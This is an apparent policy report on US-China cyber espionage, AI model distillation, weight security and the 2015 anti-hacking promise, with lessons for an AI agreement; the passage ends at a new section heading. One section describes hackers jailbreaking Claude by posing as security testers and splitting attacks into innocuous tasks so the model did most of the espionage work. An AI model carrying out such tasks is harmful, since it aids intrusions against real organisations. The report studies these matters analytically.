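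The EU's wording would be true even if the hackers were private criminals. All member states have to agree on such a statement, and some had seen less of the evidence or had more trade to lose. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations groundless and said the United States was the world's largest source of cyberattacks.

The Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, which American officials disclosed in 2024, was more successful. The intruders entered at least nine American telecommunications companies, collected records of who had called whom, and reached systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Their targets included the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice-president. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries, seven of them in the EU, published a joint technical warning, naming three Chinese companies as suppliers to China's army and intelligence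 services. Beijing denies any part in the hacking.

In May 2025, the Czech Republic accused APT31, a group it associates with China's Ministry of State Security, of attacking an unclassified network of its Foreign Ministry since 2022. The government said an investigation by four Czech agencies had established this with a high degree of certainty, but it published little of the evidence. The EU condemned the campaign and expressed solidarity, while the Chinese embassy in Prague rejected the accusation. The Czech investigation weakens the argument that European governments merely repeat American accusations.

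The best public evidence of American spying comes from the secret files of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave thousands of these files to journalists. He told the South China Morning Post that the NSA had hacked targets in Hong Kong and mainland China, including Tsinghua University. The US government condemned the leak but did not seriously dispute that the documents were genuine.

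The United States has also spied on European leaders. In October 2013 Germany's government said it had information that American intelligence might have monitored Angela Merkel's phone. The White House replied that it was not monitoring her and would not do so, but did not say whether it had in the past. German prosecutors closed their investigation in 2015 because they lacked evidence that would stand up in court. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used Danish internet cables to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway. Europeans thus have reason to distrust both powers they would negotiate with.

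President Trump has been more open about American spying than most presidents. When a Fox News interviewer raised Chinese hacking and theft with him in June 2025, he answered, "You don't think we do that to them? We do." He did not confirm any particular operation, but his admission makes it hard for American negotiators to demand an end to all spying.

### Stealing for companies

Washington accepts spying for national security but objects to a state stealing secrets for its companies. On the day of the Exchange statements, the Justice Department announced charges against three officers of the Ministry of State Security in Hainan province and a hacker who worked for them. According to the indictment, they hid behind a front company and from 2011 to 2018 stole research on submersibles, self-driving vehicles, chemicals and infectious diseases from victims in a dozen countries. Part of that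 period falls after China's 2015 promise to stop commercial hacking. The men are out of reach of American courts, so no trial has tested the evidence. A grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, a much lower standard than conviction requires.

China answers that the United States hacks companies too, including Huawei. In March 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had entered servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The agency wanted to know whether Huawei worked with the Chinese army, and hoped to use the company's equipment to spy on customers in other countries. *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had also copied the source code of some Huawei products. China's Ministry of State Security repeated the accusation in 2023 and said the access began in 2009.

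The White House replied that it didn't pass intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive, and no public evidence shows that any of them received Huawei's code. The Huawei case therefore doesn't undermine the distinction between spying for national security and spying for commercial advantage. But that distinction suits a country whose companies already lead, and Huawei lost control of its secrets whatever the NSA meant to do with them.

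### Hidden access to infrastructure

American agencies say Volt Typhoon has entered communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In February 2024 they reported that it had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The group uses a network's own administrative tools, so it leaves little malicious code behind. The agencies had high confidence that it was preparing to cause disruption, because the victims had few secrets worth stealing and the hackers had tried to move from office computers to the machines that control physical equipment.

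China's national computer-virus centre replied in April 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. It accused American intelligence agencies of inventing the link to Beijing to win money from Congress.

A year later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the operation in private. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Wang Lei, a Foreign Ministry official, reportedly linked the attacks on American infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as both an admission and a warning, but the remark was indirect and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. China still denies responsibility in public. If the account is right, those denials are poor evidence of what it has done.

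China has made a similar accusation against the United States. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which supplies the exact time to China's communications, finance and power networks. It said the NSA broke into employees' foreign-made phones in March 2022 through a flaw in a messaging service and later used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers. According to the ministry, the NSA used 42 hacking tools there from August 2023 to June 2024 and tried to reach the high-precision timing system.

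The NSA neither confirmed nor denied China's claim that it had entered the centre in Xi'an, and American officials responded by accusing China of hacking. Chinese authorities described the tools in some detail, but outsiders can't check who used them. The purpose is also uncertain, because the same access could be used for collecting information or for sabotage. The claim is plausible, because a directive leaked by Snowden shows that Barack Obama ordered officials in 2012 to list foreign targets for possible cyberattack, though it doesn't prove that the NSA entered the centre.

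### A convicted engineer and an AI-run hacking campaign

The AI technology case tested most thoroughly in court involved no hacking. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into a supercomputer to a personal account. To avoid detection, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs. While still at Google, he was working with one Chinese technology company and setting up another.

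Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't secret because Google let thousands of employees see them, but the jury disagreed. Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. It doesn't require that the government asked for the theft, so the verdict does not show that Beijing directed him. He took information about how to build AI infrastructure, not model weights.

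In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude model in espionage attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attack. A few of the attacks succeeded, but Claude hindered the hackers by reporting passwords that didn't work.

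Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It could see the hackers' instructions to its model, which is unusually good evidence of what they did. But it published almost nothing to support the link to China, and security researchers complained that they couldn't check the claim. Beijing says it opposes all hacking.

### Why distillation is disputed as theft

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and information from other companies. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a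 letter to lawmakers that month.

The White House took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American AI models, and warned that the copies could lack the safeguards of the originals (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*). The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to sanction foreigners who extract key features of closed American models (The New Indian Express, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

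The U.S. government's fullest case is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a public warning issued in September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not say it had ordered them, which would be a much stronger charge.

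Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the alleged methods. The companies send questions through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the country they come from, and spread them over pools of paid accounts to stay under usage limits. Signs of distillation include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately. The agencies suggested that American companies quietly switch suspected users to a weaker model or alter the answers they get. Innocent heavy users might then receive worse answers without knowing why.

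The agencies' public numbers do not support their claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of the total. That fraction may understate the benefit, because a small set of good worked solutions can teach a model a lot late in its training. According to Help Net Security, the agencies also said that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million ignored the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, the company said that its base model had absorbed OpenAI's answers from ordinary web pages and that it had not deliberately included them.

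Beijing rejects the accusations. In April a Foreign Ministry spokesman called them groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry, The New Indian Express reported. When American officials raised the possibility of sanctions in July, China told Washington to stop politicising technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In response to the September warning, the Commerce Ministry said the claims had no legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

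The American agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The agencies object to companies that hide who they are and break the terms of service, which typically forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model.

Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, but it isn't necessarily theft. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it), but not obtaining a secret through misrepresentation. A Chinese laboratory that paid for answers under its own name would therefore have a much better defence than one that used thousands of false accounts. Copyright is little help to American companies because the US Copyright Office doesn't register material that an AI produced without a human author.

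China's complaint of a double standard has some force, because American companies trained their own models on books and websites, often without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The New Indian Express adds that Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built a product on a Chinese open model. That comparison is weaker, since the Chinese developer had published its model for others to use. Overall, the evidence of concealment is fairly strong, whether distillation is theft is debatable, and the public evidence of state direction is weakest.

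### The Nvidia affair

The allegations that preceded Jensen Huang's resignation as head of Nvidia concern personal contacts and chip smuggling, not hacking. They centre on Alice Huang, who is not related to him and was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov traced Megaspeed to a Chinese gaming company with state investors. Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. It denies breaking US export law.

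On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). On 8 November Jensen Huang told his staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation. He resigned on 12 November, a day after a report that he had had a second affair with an Nvidia executive, so the spying allegation may not have been the only reason. The board reinstated him on 23 November. It said that after hearing from senior American officials it was confident his return posed no risk to national security, according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026).

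The next day, intelligence officials gave congressional staff a more cautious account than the first reports. They had no indication so far that China had told Alice Huang to collect information on Nvidia's CEO, or that she had passed on anything of significant value, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*. She had been in contact with an officer of the Ministry of State Security since at least spring 2025. The officials did not rule out that she had passed on some intelligence after the relationship began, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by ABP Live's *China Did Not Orchestrate Jensen Huang Affair For Spying*.

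Hindustan Times' *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress* reported that American officials disagree about whether she is a spy. Some insist that passing any information to China makes her one, while others find her links circumstantial, because Chinese business people often have to stay in touch with the security services. CBS News reported that the briefers left out a classified memo from the spring that drew partly on intercepted communications, although both intelligence committees had asked for it. Even the members of Congress who oversee the intelligence agencies had to judge the case from part of the evidence.

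The Straits Times reported that China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations "groundless" and "a smear". Its spokeswoman Mao Ning said Washington should stop inventing spy stories as a pretext for restricting technology, according to Global Times' *Nvidia founder Jensen Huang’s abrupt resignation amid politically charged ‘Chinese spy’ allegations*. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules four days after Huang's resignation, though the timing doesn't prove that the affair was the cause. Trump and Xi did not discuss the allegations when they met that week, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

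The smuggling question is separate and also unsettled. Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about servers, and they never investigated her for espionage, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. They warned her for playing down her role in Megaspeed and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company.

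Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that smuggled Nvidia chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says Alice Huang sought job*. He did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information, The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reported. Many lawmakers were unconvinced, and some said Nvidia's general counsel had contradicted him in private testimony, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). A day later, Nvidia's board said senior managers had not reported their relationships as company rules required, according to Infobae's *El directorio de Nvidia reveló que Jensen Huang es el foco* (2026).

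So far the evidence of smuggling and of weak controls at Nvidia is stronger than the evidence of espionage. Export controls depend heavily on chip companies knowing their customers, so those weaknesses matter even if Alice Huang passed on nothing.

### Whether laboratories can keep a state out

There is no publicly known case of a state stealing a frontier model's closed weights, but this is only slightly reassuring because such a theft can go unnoticed. Weights have also leaked without hacking. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

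The standard study of how AI model weights could be stolen is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. It identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | RAND's example of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
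| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

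Nevo and colleagues concluded that no laboratory could yet reach SL5. They thought getting there would take years and need government help, because companies can't screen staff, inspect supply chains or track foreign spies as well as a state can. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and paying outsiders to try to steal them.

Laboratories have improved their security since then. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protection for its strongest model, with more than 100 security measures, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. By the company's own standard, the protection wasn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security levels between SL2 and SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. Gladstone AI, a consultancy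 that favours tighter security, studied American data centres and concluded in April 2025 that they were vulnerable to Chinese espionage, partly because they used Chinese components. Much of this evidence comes from the laboratories or from advocates, so outsiders can't say with confidence which level any company has reached.

One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave its network, which gives defenders more time to notice a theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it out would take about 22 hours at 100 million bits a second, but about 93 days at one million. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

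AI has also changed how attacks can be carried out since RAND drew up its levels. RAND described attackers by their staff and budgets, but in the GTG-1002 campaign a model carried out most of the operation. The best American models also completed most of the simulated attack that AISI and CAISI set them in July 2026. If AI can replace many of the 100 people in RAND's SL4 example, more states and perhaps some criminal groups could mount such an operation. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

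Better protection for weights would not stop distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see the model's answers. The company can check who its customers are and limit how much they ask, but each restriction also drives away some honest customers.

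## What the 2015 US-China promise on commercial hacking showed

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to help their own countries' businesses. This is the most direct agreement the two countries have made on cyber espionage, so it is the closest test of how a similar promise about AI might work. Chinese intrusions into foreign companies fell sharply, but the decline had begun more than a year before the promise. By late 2018 the US government was publicly accusing China of breaking it.

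### What the two presidents promised

According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the US and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and private business records, to give companies or industries a competitive edge.

The promise covers only "cyber-enabled" theft, which leaves out an employee who carries documents home, and only support given "knowingly", which leaves out a government that is unaware of hackers on its territory. According to the Obama administration's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi told Obama that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. The words about intent matter most, because stealing the design of a jet engine for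 a civilian manufacturer breaks the promise, but stealing it for the air force does not. Adam Segal and Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations point out in *A New Old Threat* that defence contractors and makers of technology with both civilian and military uses might therefore have had no protection.

The promise did not cover spying on governments. A few months earlier, hackers whom American officials linked to China had taken records on about 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel agency. That was probably the most damaging Chinese operation of the period, and the promise would not have forbidden it. Obama couldn't have asked for a ban on such spying without giving up similar American operations.

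Along with the promise, the two governments set up a dialogue between ministers, who would meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. The US Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security would lead the American side. China's side would include the Ministry of State Security, which the US government later accused of much of the hacking. Each government agreed to respond in good time to the other's requests for help with investigations, and a hotline would be used to resolve problems with those requests. But they set no deadline for responses and didn't specify who would judge a suspected breach or what would follow one.

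### The threat that came first

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies, the first time the United States had charged another state's personnel with commercial cyber theft. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let him freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking. By late summer, newspapers reported that his officials had prepared sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

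Xi was due in Washington days later for his first state visit, which sanctions would have overshadowed. Segal and Laskai report that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. After the deal, Obama told reporters that he could still impose sanctions for past or future hacking, and asked, "are words followed by actions?" Xi replied that the Americans should raise any concerns through existing channels and not politicise the issue.

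### How FireEye counted intrusions

The two governments had not agreed on a way to measure compliance, so the best public evidence came from FireEye, a company that sold protection against hackers. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed the activity of 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The report used FireEye's investigations of break-ins, its monitoring of customers' networks and data from its security products. It counted 262 break-ins to victims' networks by these groups from February 2013 to May 2016, with 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

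FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) describes a FireEye report that the number of intrusions active in a given month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. FireEye had a commercial interest in making the threat look serious, so its report of a fall is more credible than a report of a rise would have been.

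The monthly figures exaggerate the fall, however. Four months with 70 active intrusions each would add up to 280, more than the total of 262, so the graph almost certainly counts each intrusion in every month it lasts. The number active is roughly the number of new intrusions a month times the average number of months they last, so it can fall just because victims throw the hackers out sooner. In the cases that FireEye's investigators handled, from all countries, the median time before a victim discovered an intrusion fell from 229 days in 2013 to 146 in 2015. That alone would reduce 70 active intrusions to about 45, but not to five.

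FireEye's counts for the final months are the least reliable. If a typical victim takes about five months to notice an intrusion, most intrusions that began in 2016 were still undiscovered when FireEye published in June. This delay hardly affects the figures for 2014, so the evidence is much stronger for when the decline began than for how large it was.

FireEye could also count only intrusions that it saw and could link to a known group. Hackers who changed all their tools might have disappeared from the count without stopping work. The count also included attacks on governments and thefts of military secrets, not just commercial thefts from companies. FireEye said it often couldn't tell military from commercial purposes without knowing how the thieves used the data, and gave navigation technology as an example. A fall in the count was therefore evidence of compliance but not proof, and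 a single intrusion couldn't prove a breach.

### Why the intrusions fell

The promise can't have started a decline that began more than a year earlier, though it may have helped to keep the number low. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word. Even Rob Joyce, the National Security Agency official who in 2018 accused China of breaking the promise, said it had worked at first, according to China Economic Review's *US accuses China of breaking Obama-era cybertheft agreement*. His view carries weight because he had access to secret intelligence and because the concession weakened his accusation. But FireEye found no coordinated change in how the groups operated, which one might expect if Beijing had ordered them all to stop. One group kept using the same tools to attack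 chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016.

American pressure fits the dates better. Prosecutors charged the five army officers in May 2014, and the decline began soon afterwards. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline but could explain the extra drop before Xi's visit. Still, the timing of one indictment is weak evidence that it caused the decline.

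Xi was also reorganising the army. His campaign against corruption targeted officers who used state resources for their own ends, probably including hackers who sold stolen secrets on the side. In February 2014 he took charge of a new central body for internet security. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, wrote that American intelligence officials largely agreed that the fall in hacking was part of his effort to bring the army under tighter control. But the reform that people cite most often, the creation of the Strategic Support Force to run military cyber operations, came only on 31 December 2015, about eighteen months after the count began to fall.

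The least flattering explanation is that China's hackers became harder to catch. Segal and Laskai think Beijing may have been moving the work from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security anyway, and got diplomatic credit for the change. An American indictment from December 2018 supports this. It accused hackers working with the ministry of breaking into companies that manage other companies' computer networks since about 2014. One such break-in can give access to dozens of clients, so fewer intrusions may not mean less theft.

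Stealth can't be the whole explanation, because hackers using Chinese-language tools became more visible elsewhere. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016 (Segal, *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*). Kurt Baumgartner, a Kaspersky researcher, told Reuters (2016) that the group APT15 had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to government targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics.

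The most likely explanation is that American pressure and Xi's army reforms started the fall in intrusions, and that the promise helped keep them low for a year or two. Some of the hackers who seemed to have stopped had probably changed their targets or methods.

### How the promise broke down

The supporting arrangements worked at first. Officials met in December 2015 and June 2016, agreed on how to request help with cybercrime, and practised responding to simulated incidents. Segal reported that by August 2016 China's police ministry said the hotline was running. Officials met again that December. In October 2017 they held the dialogue under a new name, and both governments said they would keep carrying out the 2015 agreement. There were no further rounds of the dialogue before the United States accused China of breaking the promise.

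A case from November 2017 shows how hard it was to prove a breach. American prosecutors charged three people at Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite-navigation equipment. They said the hackers took Trimble's commercial secrets between December 2015 and March 2016, within months of the promise. Prosecutors did not allege that the Chinese government had ordered or supported the theft, although security researchers had already linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security. Unless the government had ordered or supported it, the theft was an ordinary crime and not a breach of the promise.

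In a March 2018 report on China's technology policies, the US Trade Representative accused the Chinese government of having supported intrusions into American companies for more than a decade, Asia Times reported. The president repeated the accusation in a memorandum that ordered action on tariffs (Federal Register, 2018). In an update that November, the trade office said China "shows no sign of ceasing" the practice, according to MeriTalk.

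Asked publicly on 8 November 2018 whether China was breaking the agreement, Joyce answered, "We think they are", but said the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 and that the question was "not black and white" (The Himalayan Times' *US accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking agreement* (2018)). The agreement set no threshold for a violation. A fall of 80% could count as success, or as continued cheating because the promise had been to stop altogether.

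Ross Rustici of the security company Cybereason told C4ISRNET (2018) that China had made the promise for fear of sanctions or tariffs, and had little reason to keep it once Trump imposed tariffs anyway. This may explain why hacking increased in 2018, but it can't explain the thefts from Trimble or the attacks on network-management companies, which came earlier.

On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department charged two members of APT10, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with the attacks on network-management companies. This time prosecutors said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin, and American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 promise. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, accused the United States of fabricating facts and demanded that it drop the charges. She said China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial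 secrets. Neither government withdrew from the promise, so it nominally remains in effect.

China made similar promises to Britain in October 2015, Germany in June 2016, and Australia and Canada in 2017. The G20, a group of major economies that includes China, accepted the same rule in November 2015. These promises were no easier to verify, but they gave other governments their own grounds for complaint. In December 2018 Britain said APT10's hacking broke China's commitments to Britain and the G20, which made it harder for Beijing to treat the matter as just another dispute with Washington.

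### Choosing an answer to a suspected breach

A government that suspects a breach can complain privately, accuse the other side together with allies, charge individuals, impose sanctions or leave the agreement.

| Response | American use against Chinese hacking | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private complaint | The dialogue and hotline of 2015 | Protects secret sources and lets the accused stop quietly | The accused can ignore it at little cost |
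| Joint naming | December 2018 and July 2021 | Shows that other governments believe the charge | Costs the accused little except reputation |
| Indictment | 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2021 | Sets out detailed evidence | The suspects usually stay in China |
| Sanctions | Threatened in 2015, reportedly held back in 2018 and 2025 | Can hurt those who profit | Invites retaliation |
| Withdrawal | Not used | Frees the victim from its own promise | The United States said it had no such hacking to resume |

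The United States and its allies publicly blamed China for hacking in 2018 and again in 2021, after the attack on Microsoft Exchange. Both times, the United States also brought indictments but imposed no sanctions on China. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2018 that some officials had wanted sanctions, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin objected because they might disrupt trade talks.

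Indictments occasionally lead to convictions. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in March 2016 to his part in stealing data on American military aircraft. But the five army officers charged in 2014 and the two APT10 suspects charged in December 2018 have never appeared in an American court. Segal and Laskai therefore wanted Washington to punish the companies that benefit from stolen secrets, many of which need American customers or suppliers.

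The US Commerce Department did something similar in October 2018, when it banned American exports to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker accused of obtaining secrets from the American company Micron. The ban wrecked Jinhua's plans to mass-produce memory chips. In 2024 an American judge acquitted the company of the theft. Trade restrictions can hurt a company far more than an indictment, but they can do so before a court has tested the evidence.

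The Trump administration faced the choice again in late 2025. It had planned to sanction the Ministry of State Security and its contractors over the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone companies. In December, the *Financial Times*, citing current and former US officials, reported that the administration had paused the plan to protect the trade truce Trump and Xi had reached in October, as Firstpost noted. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A US official did not confirm the pause but told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security" (Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025)). Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their actions against China during economic talks, and that the US could still use indictments,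 visa restrictions and cyber operations.

The pause shows how trade can limit American responses, but not how Washington would enforce the 2015 promise, because Salt Typhoon was mainly spying for intelligence, which the promise allowed. *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit* (Alper, February 2026) reported that the administration had shelved several other measures, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in US data centres. Two of the article's sources said that officials responsible for foreign technology threats had been told to "focus on Iran and Russia". The Commerce Department replied that it was still actively using its powers against such threats.

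China had much more leverage in 2025 than in 2015. It is by far the largest producer of rare earths, which manufacturers around the world need. Under the October truce, China agreed to keep exporting them, while Trump lowered tariffs (The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce with the US* (2026)). In 2015 Xi wanted to protect his state visit, but ten years later Trump wanted to protect the truce, which made sanctions riskier for the United States to threaten.

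This changes the earlier rule that a self-interested state keeps an agreement if *p* × *L* > *g*. That rule assumed that a state that notices cheating will respond. If it responds only with probability *r*, the condition becomes *p* × *r* × *L* > *g*. If the victim has an 80% chance of noticing and then a 25% chance of acting, the cheat faces the penalty only one time in five, so the penalty must be more than five times the gain. A smaller penalty that the victim would certainly impose could deter more.

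### Lessons for an agreement on AI

Washington and Beijing were able to make the promise because it covered only commercial hacking and let them continue the other spying that neither would give up. An AI agreement could likewise cover one dangerous practice without restricting the rest of the competition. It could also copy the regular meetings between named officials and the parallel promises to other countries, which later made it easier for those countries to object to commercial hacking.

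But the test of intent failed, and it would probably fail for AI too. Compliance with a promise not to train models for cyberattack would be very hard to judge, since the same skills help defenders find flaws in their own systems. Negotiators would do better to regulate acts that the other side can observe, such as sending a warning within 24 hours of learning about an incident.

The word "knowingly" would also cause trouble. American agencies think Beijing is probably aware that Chinese companies distil American models, but that doesn't mean it supports them. In 2015 the two governments promised "timely responses", but each could decide what that meant. A stronger text would require a government to investigate within a fixed time of receiving evidence about one of its companies.

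The two governments would also need to agree on what to count, and start counting before they sign. FireEye's figures went back more than two and a half years before the promise. If the figures had begun in September 2015, the low numbers of 2016 would have looked like a result of the promise, and few people would have asked whether army reforms or indictments had contributed.

An AI agreement could give each country a way to respond to cheating that the promise on hacking lacked. The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies, so China would not lose any American restraint by cheating. China had to fear only penalties from outside the agreement, which Washington often hesitated to impose. If an AI agreement limited something both countries actually do, each could respond to a breach by lifting its own limit, without putting a trade deal at risk.

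## How suspicion of spying changes the bargain

Suspicion of spying affects how far two governments believe each other's promises, how cautious the one ahead in AI can be, and how much inspection each will accept. Ordinary espionage does little damage to trust, far less than a broken promise does. Inspection is the hardest problem because the access inspectors need to detect cheating also exposes secrets.

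### What spying reveals about reliability

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing would keep an AI agreement, and then catches Chinese hackers reading American diplomats' email. Suppose also, for illustration, that investigators would find such spying by 80% of states that would keep the agreement and 95% of states that would break it. Of 100 possible rivals, investigators would catch 48 of the 60 that would keep the agreement and 38 of the 40 that would break it. So 48 of the 86 states caught spying, or about 56%, would still keep the agreement. Washington has learned very little about whether Beijing would keep it, because almost every capable state spies.

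Now suppose Washington discovers that Beijing has broken a specific promise, such as the 2015 one on commercial hacking. If 20% of reliable states and 80% of unreliable ones would break such a promise, then 12 of the 60 reliable states and 32 of the 40 unreliable ones would have done so. Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing is reliable would fall from 60% to 12 in 44, or about 27%.

The difference could decide whether restraint makes sense. When both governments fear disaster, as in the high-danger game described earlier, a government benefits from holding back only if the other is more likely than not to do the same. It would therefore hold back if it put that chance at 56%, but not at 27%. If mutual restraint were worth much more, the required chance would be only just over 20%, and a deal would still be possible even after a broken promise.

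Doubt about who did the hacking reduces the loss of trust. If Beijing kept its word, Washington should trust it more, because about 86% of states that keep such a promise (48 of 56) are reliable. If Washington is 80% sure of a breach, it should put the chance that Beijing is reliable at 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 86%, or about 39%. That is still below one half, so even a moderately confident accusation can seriously damage trust.

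The 20% figure may be too low for AI, because a state might break a promise about trade secrets for their value yet keep one that it thought protected its survival. If 40% of reliable states would break the promise on hacking, the discovery would lower belief that the state is reliable to about 43% instead of 27%. Further discoveries of the same kind of spying should count for less each time, since Washington already assumes that Beijing spies on governments.

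Beijing can make the same calculation about the United States. By this reasoning, Chinese negotiators should worry less that the NSA broke into Huawei's servers than that Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal.

### What theft does to caution

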